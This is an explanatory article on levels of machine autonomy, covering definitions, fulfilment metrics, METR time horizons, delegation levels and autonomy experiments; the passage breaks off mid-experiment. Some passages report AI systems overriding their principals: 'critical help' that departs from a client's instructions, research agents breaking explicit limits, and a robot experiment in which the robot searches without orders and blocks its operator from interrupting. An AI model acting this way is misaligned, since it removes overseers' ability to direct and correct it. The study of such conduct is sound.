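# Levels of autonomy in artificial agents, and how observers judge them

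## What it means to call a machine autonomous

A machine's autonomy is its capacity to act by itself. People apply the word to vacuum cleaners, drones, spacecraft, trading programs and software agents that run on language models, and they often mean different things by it. It comes from the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "law", so an autonomous being is literally a law to itself. *On Autonomy*, a set of university lecture slides by Omicini, reproduces a dictionary entry that lists several senses: self-government, a region that governs itself, freedom from outside control, and a moral sense that goes back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

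Two meanings of autonomy matter most for machines: independence, which is freedom from the control of others, and self-government, which is control by something within the agent that directs what it does. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) surveys how several disciplines use the word for human beings and sorts most accounts into these two groups, though it calls self-government "self-determination". An agent can have more of one than the other. A child whose parents have grounded her has lost some independence, but she still has wishes, weighs them and makes plans. A robot that roams a building at random, with no operator and no destination, is about as independent as a machine can be, but it does not govern itself.

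An agent must also be independent of someone or something. Huber (1999), in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, concluded from this that autonomy is a relation between an agent and outside influences, so it cannot be judged by examining the agent alone. He objected to colleagues who judged autonomy by an agent's goals or motivations, wherever those came from, because an agent under complete outside domination could then still count as autonomous. Much of the later disagreement about whether a machine's goals must be its own concerns the same question of outside influence.

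### Agents, directives and operators

An *agent* is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A *goal* is a state of affairs that the agent's behaviour works to bring about or maintain. A *directive* is an instruction from someone else that tells the agent, in more or less detail, what to do. The *operator* is the person who controls or steers the agent while it runs, as distinct from the designer, whose work is usually finished by then. An *observer* is a person or program that watches the agent and forms a judgement about it. An observer may attribute more or less autonomy to an agent than it has.

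The mention of a goal keeps the class of agents from including everything. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook has a very broad definition, which covers anything that one can regard as sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every computer program qualifies. They define an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then stops.

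Franklin and Graesser were partly answering Pattie Maes of MIT, who in 1995 described autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit a complex, changing environment, "sense and act autonomously" in it, and so achieve the goals they were designed for. Her definition is circular because it uses "autonomously" to explain "autonomous". It also leaves the goals to the designer. Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" does this too, though less obviously, because they allow that some other agent may have designed a software agent's goals into it.

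### Automation and autonomy

Many machines run without an operator but still don't seem autonomous. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz use two kinds of toaster to illustrate the difference between automation and autonomy. The first heats all bread for the same fixed time, even if some of it burns. This is automation, a fixed pattern of action that a machine carries out whether or not it has the desired effect. The second senses how brown the bread is and stops at the right level. Because its action depends on the state of the world, on the usual account it counts as autonomous rather than automated.

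A toaster with a timer and a toaster with a sensor both work without an operator while the bread is in them, so that can't be what distinguishes them. Russell and Norvig offer a better test, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that many authors still rely on this test. The timer depends on the designer's guess about the bread, which the sensor replaces with a reading. But the toaster with the sensor is only slightly more autonomous, because the designer still wrote the rule for when to stop.

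Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, would probably say the sensing toaster has no autonomy. They class a system as automatic if it cannot learn or set new goals, performs a fixed set of tasks, and adapts only in ways someone has programmed. Their example is a driverless subway, which is a complex machine. It seems better to treat automation and autonomy as a continuum, with the sensing toaster somewhere near the automatic end, than to argue over the exact border.

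### Three criteria

Most of what people mean by a machine's autonomy falls under one of three criteria. The first is that the agent works without direct help. Direct help is any intervention by a person or another agent during the task, such as taking over the controls or freeing a stuck wheel. Earlier work, such as building the machine or choosing its task, does not count. A robot vacuum that cleans its assigned area unaided meets this criterion very well. A robot fails it entirely if a hidden experimenter controls its every movement, an arrangement researchers call "Wizard of Oz". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which relies on this idea. Because the agent must accomplish the task as well as act independently, one formal measure, *fulfilment*, is the share of an agent's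 possible courses of behaviour that reach the goal without help.

An agent may also be autonomous because it decides for itself how to carry out a directive. *Discretion* is the range of choices that a directive leaves to the agent. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a programmer gives a mobile robot either a list of moves (forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre) or only a destination, so that the robot has to work out the path. Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, developed a similar definition in stages. They started with freedom from human intervention. They widened this to freedom from intervention by any other agent, because a human user may be far removed from any one agent in a large system, and added that the agent must be actively pursuing goals. But no agent escapes every influence, since others alter its surroundings and tell it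 things that change its beliefs. Barber and Martin therefore limited intervention to telling an agent which goals or subtasks to take up in serving its larger purpose. They defined autonomy as "an agent's active use of its capabilities to pursue its goals", with no other agent intervening in the decisions about how to pursue them.

Writers on language models have kept the idea. Anthropic's description of agents, which Lassiter and Bent set beside OpenAI's, stresses the model's control over how it accomplishes a task. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) allows an autonomous agent to take a high-level goal from its user, provided that the agent remains the main decision-maker. Its example of agents with little autonomy is trading algorithms on financial exchanges, which interact at scale but carry out strategies that people chose.

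The most demanding criterion is that the agent has goals of its own, which it generated or adopted through its own processes rather than simply having them installed. Pianca and Santucci describe gradual steps toward this, in which a robot learns how to do an assigned task, chooses which tasks to work on from a supplied set, or discovers possible goals and picks among them. They reserve full autonomy for a machine that develops its own final goals, the ends that all its other aims serve, and in 2022 they regarded such a machine as hypothetical.

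*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals. The goals may come from anywhere, including the agent's maker. A program that keeps pursuing the goal its owner wrote, after the owner has given up all authority over the program, would be autonomous by this definition but not if autonomy depends on the origin of its goals.

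### A thermostat, a rover and a coding agent

A thermostat switches a heater or an air conditioner on and off to hold a room near a chosen temperature. Franklin and Graesser put it at the bottom of their class of autonomous agents, with one or two senses and a single action. Goodrich and colleagues call it autonomous in that it needs no human input, but not in the sense that it can produce many interesting behaviours. Barber and Martin thought that people who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous usually have different goals in mind. It maintains the temperature by itself but does not choose which temperature to maintain. They therefore assess autonomy separately for each goal, then consider how much each goal should count in an overall judgement.

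*The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, by Scheutz and Crowell, quotes an earlier comparison of two commands to an unmanned vehicle: "go straight 10 meters" and find evidence of stratification (layers) in a rock. If the vehicle is on another planet, the second command leaves open where to drive, which rocks to examine and when the evidence is good enough. The hardware may be identical in both cases, but the second command gives the vehicle more discretion. It could also easily make the vehicle less independent, because the vehicle may well need more help. Driving ten metres over flat ground should require none, whereas a search for layered rock offers many more chances to get stuck, and engineers may have to step in repeatedly.

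A language-model coding agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code, takes a written request, edits files, runs the result, reads the errors and tries again. In late 2026 the abilities of such models are rising so fast that they are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. The models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard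 for employees.

A coding agent has almost no discretion when a user asks it to rename one variable, but a great deal when the user asks why a program runs slowly. The user sets the goal in both cases, although the agent will set itself smaller goals along the way.

A machine that ranks high on one criterion may therefore rank low on others. The thermostat needs no help, but it has almost no discretion and no goal of its own. The robot that wanders at random has no operator, but it also has no goal, so strictly it is not even an agent. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes a related distinction between self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because failure would have been so costly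 that the agency had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. People can also make the opposite mistake and leave a machine free in a situation it is not competent to handle. Researchers still group some of these properties together. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for instance, treats freedom from outside control and the self-generation of goals as parts of one capacity.

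### Intelligence and moral autonomy

Autonomy is easy to confuse with intelligence, and this confusion has made experimental results harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which greater autonomy led people to trust a robot more and another in which it led them to trust it less. Both findings may be true, because the first study appears to have measured autonomy as the level of human intervention and the second as the robot's cognitive capabilities.

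A machine's autonomy is separate from its intelligence. A thermostat operates alone with almost no intelligence, while a very capable coding agent may have to wait for a person to approve each command. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as a design decision rather than a capability. They define it as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement.

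This fits the coding agent well, since the same model becomes more autonomous when its user turns approvals off. It fits the first criterion less well, because no design decision will make an incompetent machine finish a job unaided.

Autonomy also has a separate, moral meaning. For Kant, an autonomous will follows a moral law that it gives itself, regardless of its desires. Kim and colleagues apply the term to a robot that can select actions by moral reasoning, not to one whose behaviour merely has moral consequences. A robot programmed to encourage patients to take their medication, for example, affects their welfare without reasoning about right and wrong. Scheutz and Crowell tied human autonomy to accountability, since people want to make their own decisions partly because they want to answer for them. They argued that robots lack the reflective self-awareness this requires and are self-governing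 only in a weak sense, such as moving from point A to point B without human intervention. A rover that chooses its own rocks has a richer autonomy than this, but nobody would blame it for a bad choice.

### The narrow sense common in robotics

When researchers in human-robot interaction define autonomy, they usually mean that a human operator has little involvement while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research papers from four leading venues in the field that mentioned autonomy in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238, the word was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", with no definition stated or implied. Another 235 defined it, openly or by implication, and 178 of those, about three quarters, used the low-involvement definition. Only three defined it by the robot's own orientation towards a goal, which Kim and colleagues take to require only that the robot hold an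 internal representation of the goal, wherever the goal came from.

A robot vacuum fully meets the usual robotics definition of autonomy but falls far short of the stricter conditions in accounts of human autonomy. In philosophy's hierarchical model, a person is autonomous because she can endorse or reject her own desires, as when someone who wants to overeat wishes she didn't. Self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation in psychology, contrasts actions that a person endorses with actions that outside events dictate, especially the threat of punishment. Friedrich Nietzsche's condition was being the cause of oneself, which arguably nobody meets.

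An advantage of the narrow definition is that experimenters can work with it. They vary operator involvement more often than any other form of autonomy, and one group did so by changing how long the operator neglected the robot, counting longer neglect as higher autonomy. Kim and colleagues found no comparably clear way to measure how far a robot's behaviour is left open before it starts. They considered counting the "if" statements in its code, but the program determines what the robot does in a given situation however many it contains.

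## Working without direct help

Whether a machine can work without direct help depends on the task, what counts as finishing it, and how long the machine may take. Goodrich and colleagues formalize this as a task environment, *E* = ⟨*S*, *I*, *G*, *F*, *τ*⟩. *S* is the set of all states that the relevant part of the world can be in, including the machine's own sensors, memory and motors. *I* is the set of initial states, from which the task may begin, and *G* is the set of goal states, any of which counts as success. *F*, the evolution function, describes how one state leads to the next through physics, the actions of other agents and the machine's own actions. *τ* is the time limit.

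A robot, in this account, is a hardware platform plus an algorithm, a rule that turns what the robot senses and remembers into what it does and remembers next. From any starting state the algorithm produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states in order of time. The robot's *behaviour potential* is the set of all trajectories that its algorithm can produce, from any starting state, before time runs out. Its *success potential* is the subset of those trajectories that pass through a goal state. Fulfilment is the ratio of the two:

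fulfilment = size of success potential ÷ size of behaviour potential

A fulfilment of 1 means that the robot succeeds without help wherever it starts. At 0.8, a fifth of its trajectories fail, and someone would have to step in each time. The ratio counts all failures equally, so a stuck wheel that takes five seconds to free lowers it as much as a fault that needs an hour of steering by hand.

### A thermostat and a grid

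Goodrich and colleagues first apply the measure to a thermostat in a room that has an air conditioner but no heater. The goal is to have the room at or below a chosen temperature within 20 minutes, from any starting temperature between −30 and 30 °C. The algorithm turns the air conditioner on if the room is at or above the chosen temperature and off otherwise. A room that starts cool enough already meets the goal, and a warmer one reaches it in time if the air conditioner is powerful enough. In that case, every trajectory succeeds and the thermostat's fulfilment is 1.

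Fulfilment depends on the condition about power. Suppose the chosen temperature is 22 °C and a weak air conditioner cools the room by 0.2 degrees a minute, or 4 degrees before the deadline. The thermostat then fails in rooms that start above 26 °C. If every starting temperature in the 60-degree range counts equally, fulfilment drops to 56/60, or about 0.93, although the thermostat's rule hasn't changed. Fulfilment depends even more on the choice of goal. If success meant a room between 20 and 22 °C, a machine with no heater would fail in most of the cold rooms where it currently succeeds without doing anything.

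Their other example is a grid world, a standard test problem in which a simulated robot moves one square at a time, here on a 17-by-17 grid. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the top right, past an irregular wall with only narrow passages. It earns a reward of 2 at the goal and loses 1 whenever it moves towards a wall. It moves in its intended direction only with probability *ρ*. The paper gives each of the other three directions a probability of *ρ*/3, which must be a slip, because the four probabilities would then add up to 2*ρ* instead of 1. The other three should share the remaining 1 − *ρ* equally, so that each gets 0.2 when *ρ* is 0.4.

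The robot follows the policy that earns the most reward on average when later rewards count for less. Goodrich and colleagues computed this policy for two groups of settings and ran each one 50 times.

| | Harder conditions | Easier conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the intended move (*ρ*) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Discount factor per step | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Time limit (steps) | 40 | 60 |
| Runs that reached the goal | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

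Fulfilment was therefore 0 under the harder conditions and 1 under the easier ones. In the failed runs, the robot stayed in the open area near its starting corner because its policy directed it back there. The discount factor helps explain this. The goal is at least 32 moves away, and a reward at that distance keeps about 97 per cent of its value with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, but only about 3 per cent with 0.9, which is too little to justify the risk of hitting walls in the passages.

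Three settings changed between the two groups, so this comparison alone cannot show which mattered. With only eight steps to spare, a robot that strays on 60 per cent of its moves would probably have run out of time under any policy. When Goodrich and colleagues varied the settings more widely, they found that a longer time limit raised fulfilment if the other two settings stayed the same. They also found that policies could each be optimal for their own discount factor and still differ in fulfilment, because a robot can do exactly what its rewards favour without ever finishing the task.

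All 50 runs in each group started from the same corner, so the differences between them came from chance. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

### Easy tasks, chosen states and prepared ground

Fulfilment does not measure how hard a task is. A thermostat scores 1, while a rover that completed nine out of ten difficult geological searches would score 0.9, yet hardly anyone would call the thermostat more autonomous. Goodrich and colleagues use fulfilment only to measure how little a machine relies on others. They measure capability separately, by the size of the success potential, which is small for a thermostat because its range of behaviour is tiny.

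This works well enough for two machines that face the same set of states. The sizes mean little across different tasks, because they depend on how finely someone divides the world into states. If the thermostat's starting temperatures go up in tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees, 61 starting states become 601 and its success potential grows almost tenfold, even though the thermostat is no more capable than before.

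The score also depends on which states someone decides to count. Suppose a robot vacuum has to return to its dock within ten minutes, and a tester tries it from 100 positions in a flat. It succeeds from 73 of them and gets stuck under a sofa or tangled in the fringe of a rug from the other 27, so its fulfilment is 0.73. If the manufacturer then declares those 27 positions outside the machine's intended use and removes them from the test, fulfilment rises to 73/73, or 1, even though the vacuum hasn't changed.

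Some selection of starting states is reasonable, since anyone can invent one that guarantees failure. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a ground robot dropped from an aeroplane, so they define a second version of success potential that counts only trajectories beginning in the designated initial states. A tester could abuse that version by picking the initial states after seeing the results. It is better to weight each state by how often it occurs in use, which the definition allows because "size" can be a probability instead of a count. If the 27 awkward positions make up only 2 per cent of real journeys to the dock, the vacuum's fulfilment is 0.98. That figure would be more useful to a buyer than either 0.73 or 1, though it would be lower in a home with more rugs.

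Help can also come before a task begins. A robot lawnmower may run all summer without intervention because its owner buried a wire around the lawn to keep the mower off the road. A driverless subway relies on fenced track and on signals that engineers installed years earlier. None of this is direct help, which by definition comes during the task. Without such a cut-off, nothing would qualify as autonomous, including people. Goodrich and colleagues quote the computer scientist Allen Newell on how much individuals depend on the communities that raise them.

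The cut-off lets a designer raise a machine's score by providing help before the task instead of during it. In the formal account, such preparation changes the initial states or the evolution function, much as more reliable steering did in the grid world. A fulfilment score therefore describes a machine in particular surroundings. The lawnmower would probably score much lower on a lawn without a wire.

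Other machines may also supply help. Goodrich and colleagues simulated swarms of 50, 100 and 200 robots searching for a goal, in which any robot that found it passed the location to its seven nearest neighbours. On open ground, about 45 per cent of the robots in the smallest swarm reached the goal, and larger swarms did better. With many obstacles, larger swarms did worse, because the obstacles broke up the network that carried the message. An average of 20 per cent of the robots reached the goal in swarms of 50, but a few per cent did in swarms of 200. Whether the robots work unaided depends on whether one treats the single robot or the swarm as the agent, because a neighbour's message is direct help to a single robot but part of the swarm's normal operation.

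### Able to manage alone, but not left alone

Fulfilment measures what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency, not self-directedness, which is their term for freedom from outside control. For example, a car might be able to drive a whole route by itself but have a nervous passenger who keeps taking the wheel. Its fulfilment on that route is 1, because the ratio measures what would happen without help, but its self-directedness on the actual journey is low.

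Goodrich and colleagues take self-directedness to mean that a robot starts, stops and changes its own tasks. They argue that their measure can cover this too, since a robot that selects its own goals must have an algorithm for doing so, and any algorithm has a behaviour potential and a success potential. That seems right, since one could measure how often a goal-selecting algorithm leads to success. But the measurement would not show whether somebody else can overrule the robot's selection, which is what freedom from outside control is about.

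### The hardest task an agent can do unaided

Researchers who study language-model agents have tried to address the problem of trivial tasks by asking how hard a task an agent can complete alone. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) define an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold when it works from start to finish without human intervention. In symbols, autonomy = max{*k* : *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H*}, where *SR*(*k*) is the success rate on tasks of complexity *k* and *H* is the threshold.

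Wang and colleagues measure a task's complexity by the number of steps it takes. An agent's raw record consists of low-level actions such as mouse clicks, which their procedure groups into steps with a recognisable purpose, such as adjusting the fonts of titles. They count only the finest-grained of these steps. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 per cent of two-step tasks, 85 per cent of four-step tasks and 60 per cent of six-step tasks. Its autonomy is 4 if the user demands 80 per cent reliability and 6 if the user will accept 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide how much to delegate. If an agent isn't reliable enough to implement a whole reinforcement-learning algorithm, the user can break the job into smaller parts that the agent does more reliably.

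When they applied this to agents' records from existing benchmarks, they found that success in software engineering fell sharply as complexity rose, even though developers have concentrated on that field. Agents showed more autonomy in design tasks. Agents also had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly in simpler tasks.

That last result shows a weakness in the formula, which takes the highest complexity that passes the threshold even if the agent fails at a lower one. An agent could score 6 while being unreliable at tasks of complexity 3. The step count is also only a rough guide to difficulty. It leaves out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the surroundings change, because Wang and colleagues could not estimate these reliably from task descriptions. When they had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it judged the higher-level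 task more complex in 82.6 per cent of cases.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluation nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of the successful attempts. They then have an AI agent try each task several times by itself, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The curve is logistic, and in its usual form the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off. If *b* were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

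METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, expressed as the hours the task takes a human. Many people take it for the length of time an agent can run by itself, a reading METR explicitly rejects. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go. Running time would also be a poor measure of ability, since a thermostat operates for years without intervention and a very slow agent could spend a week on an easy task. METR doesn't add up separate tasks either. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

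Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon had reached about a working week by November 2026 for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months in its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025.

The growth is better established than the number of hours. Few of METR's tasks have been very long, and in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

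Wang and colleagues object to using human time as a measure because it mixes the difficulty of a task with differences in ability between the people who attempt it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), gives this objection some support. It found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

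The time a task takes humans may not rise evenly with its difficulty for AI systems either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

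The objections to fulfilment also apply here. METR's score depends on which tasks it counts, and these have come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the suite behind its earlier figures, METR also made each task self-contained, with clear criteria that a program could check, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer rather than by someone who already knows the project.

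### Unaided and unsuccessful

An agent can also work for days with almost no help and still fail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question of a different AI paper that was not yet public. Each agent had six days to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, time on specialised processors for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper from 1 to 6.

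The agents did all of the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Of the researchers' eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the papers scored 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject), so both runs succeeded only if the goal was to carry out the experiments rather than to write a publishable paper.

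People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Strictly, all of this was direct help, though none of it supplied any of the research.

More freedom from interruption would not have saved the papers either. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed, and the reviewer built into their setup never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. These runs would still rate highly on a measure that recorded only how seldom a person intervened, which is what the usual definition of autonomy in robotics would suggest.

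Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Still, a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and Hong found that newer models also fell short on real work. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were clearly below it a year earlier.

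The agents sometimes broke explicit instructions, for example by writing papers that exceeded a nine-page limit. The graders objected most to poor choices on matters the instructions had left open, such as which data to use and how much evidence to collect before dropping a hypothesis.

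## Carrying out directives with discretion

The two research agents did worst on matters that their instructions had left open. Most instructions leave a lot open, and an agent may have to decide how to move, how to plan those movements, which sub-goals to set within the plan, or what the aim itself means. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, describe discretion as delegated decision-making, in which whoever hands over a task also hands over some of the decisions about it.

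### Four directives for a rover

The earlier comparison between driving ten metres and finding stratification comes from *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (1998), where Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues also imagined a third, far more ambitious command. A rendezvous order adapted from Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009) fits between the first two.

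| Directive | What the rover must decide |
|---|---|
| Go straight 10 metres | Movements: how to drive each wheel and correct for slipping |
| Meet me at location X at 18:00 | Also the plan: which route to take, how fast to go and when to set off |
| Find evidence of stratification in a rock | Also the sub-goals: which rocks to visit, what to measure and when the evidence is good enough |
| Find interesting images and soil samples for ten days, then return safely | Also the meaning of the aim: what counts as interesting, and how much risk is still "safe" |

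Even the first directive leaves the rover some choices, since every agent has to monitor and adjust its own actions as it carries them out. A choice adds more to discretion if the person who gave the order would care about the difference, so counting the options would not measure discretion. The rover can vary the speed of a wheel over ten metres in infinitely many ways, and nobody minds which one it picks.

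Abstract orders usually leave more discretion than concrete ones, but tight conditions can reverse this. An astronaut who asks a rover for evidence of stratification from the nearest rock, within five minutes and using only the camera, leaves it less to decide than one who tells it to go to a distant meeting place.

Dorais and colleagues thought the rovers of the near future could not carry out the ten-day command. Besides the complexity of commands, they allowed "level of autonomy" to refer to how many of its subsystems a machine controls, when it overrides manual control, and how long it operates. A rover that repeats one fixed survey for a year would rate highly for duration but use hardly any discretion.

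### Doing less or more than was asked

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the agent that delegates a task the *client* and the agent that takes it on the *contractor*. A task (*α*, *g*) consists of an action *α* and the resulting state of the world *g*. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to carry it out. In open delegation, the client specifies an abstract action or just a result, so the contractor has to find a plan and sometimes choose between several. The client can also leave open whether to act at all. Given the instruction "if it is the case, then do *x*", the contractor must work out what the condition is and when it holds.

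Clients often have to delegate openly. An astronaut at the base cannot see the ground in front of the rover, so she cannot specify every turn in advance. If she also gives each robot only part of a job, the robots may carry out a plan that nobody knows in full. The contractor's autonomy increases further if the client stops checking whether the task has succeeded.

The contractor may also do something other than what the client asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help, and their article *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000) adds "sub help". Suppose an astronaut tells a rover to drive along a ridge to site A and bring back some soil.

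| Level of help | What the rover does |
|---|---|
| Sub help | Reaches site A and photographs the soil, but brings none back |
| Literal help | Follows the ridge and brings back the soil |
| Over help | Does the same, and analyses the soil on the way home |
| Critical help | Brings back the soil, but crosses the valley because the ridge is icy |
| Critical over help | Crosses the valley and also analyses the soil |
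| Hyper-critical help | Abandons the errand to take oxygen to an astronaut whose supply is failing |

The rover's trip across the valley goes against instructions only because the astronaut specified the ridge. If she had asked only for soil from site A, the same trip would be literal help. An agent can therefore use much discretion without departing from its directive, whereas critical help overrides a decision the client has already made. Clients often welcome critical help and may expect it. But Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that even a well-meant change can disrupt other agents' parts of the plan, rest on a mistake about what an action will achieve, or exceed what the contractor's role permits.

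An experiment at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome suggests that people can like the result of critical help more than the decision to give it. In *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), 84 visitors told a small humanoid robot which artistic period they preferred. The robot then offered each of them two virtual tours, one limited to that period and a critical-help tour that also drew on other periods and took account of how much crowding the visitor would tolerate. In the statistical models, critical help raised satisfaction with the tour by about 12 per cent but lowered satisfaction with the robot's behaviour by about 9 per cent.

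Neither result is very secure. The gain appeared only among visitors who received critical help first, and the model adjusted for satisfaction with the robot's behaviour, which critical help had reduced. Visitors rated that behaviour by how satisfied they were with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed", wording that almost guarantees a good score for a robot that sticks to those habits.

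### Means and ends

Following orders looks like the opposite of autonomy, yet some orders seem to require a lot of it. Set out in steps, the puzzle is this:

1. An agent that follows an order lets someone else settle what it does.
2. The more others settle what an agent does, the less autonomous it is.
3. So following an order counts against an agent's autonomy.
4. Only an agent that can make many decisions for itself can follow a very abstract order, such as the ten-day command.
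5. An agent that makes many decisions for itself is highly autonomous.
6. So following a very abstract order counts against autonomy and also requires a high degree of it.

The usual reply is that "what an agent does" covers both its ends and its means. The order supplies the ends (steps 1 to 3) but leaves the means open (steps 4 and 5). Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, separated *executive* autonomy, which concerns means, from *motivational* autonomy, which concerns goals. In the slides for a later talk, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he called motivational autonomy the complete form. Falcone and Castelfranchi use different labels, applying "executive" to an agent that merely carries out a finished plan and calling the freedom to choose the plan *planning* autonomy.

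On this view the rover on its ten-day trip has a great deal of autonomy over means and none over ends, so there is no contradiction. Someone who decides to apply for a passport is in the reverse position, because she has chosen her own end but the passport office dictates nearly every step. Being under orders may even widen an agent's choice of means. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) argue that membership of an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by providing powers and resources. For instance, a rover that works for a base can use the base's power supply.

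The reply is harder to defend when orders are very vague. If the astronaut tells the rover only to do something useful, it could map a canyon, look for water or clean the solar panels, and choosing among these looks very much like choosing an end.

In Castelfranchi's account, an agent adopts another's goal if it has the goal because it believes the other has it, and only for as long as it believes this. If the rover would stop mapping on learning that the astronaut has no use for maps, then the map was its interpretation of her aim, but if it would carry on, it has an end that no longer depends on the order. "Do whatever you like" is a permission rather than a directive, because the rover could not get it wrong.

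The distinction still holds, but for very vague orders it depends on what the rover would do if someone corrected it. An astronaut who never comments will get whatever the rover picked, and she could not tell from its behaviour whether it was interpreting her wishes or had stopped considering them. Separating means from ends removes the contradiction, but it does not show that a client who sets the end keeps much control over what happens.

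### A robot that could put obedience second

Scheutz and Crowell tested how people react when a robot's commitment to the mission overrides its commitment to obey. In their 2007 experiment, a person led a team with a robot to explore an imaginary planet. The person had to find, measure and classify rocks, then get the data to an orbiting spacecraft within three minutes. The team failed if it sent nothing. Only the robot could transmit data or measure the planet's electromagnetic field, which interfered with the signal in a pattern that shifted over time. The robot could measure the field only at its current location.

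The robot had an overall mission goal and three other goals: obeying commands, finding and tracking a place to transmit from, and transmitting in time. It kept recalculating their priorities. In the control condition, obedience always came first. In the autonomy condition, if the team had found no transmission point after two of the three minutes, finding one could outrank obedience, and the robot would then search without orders and without letting the person interrupt.

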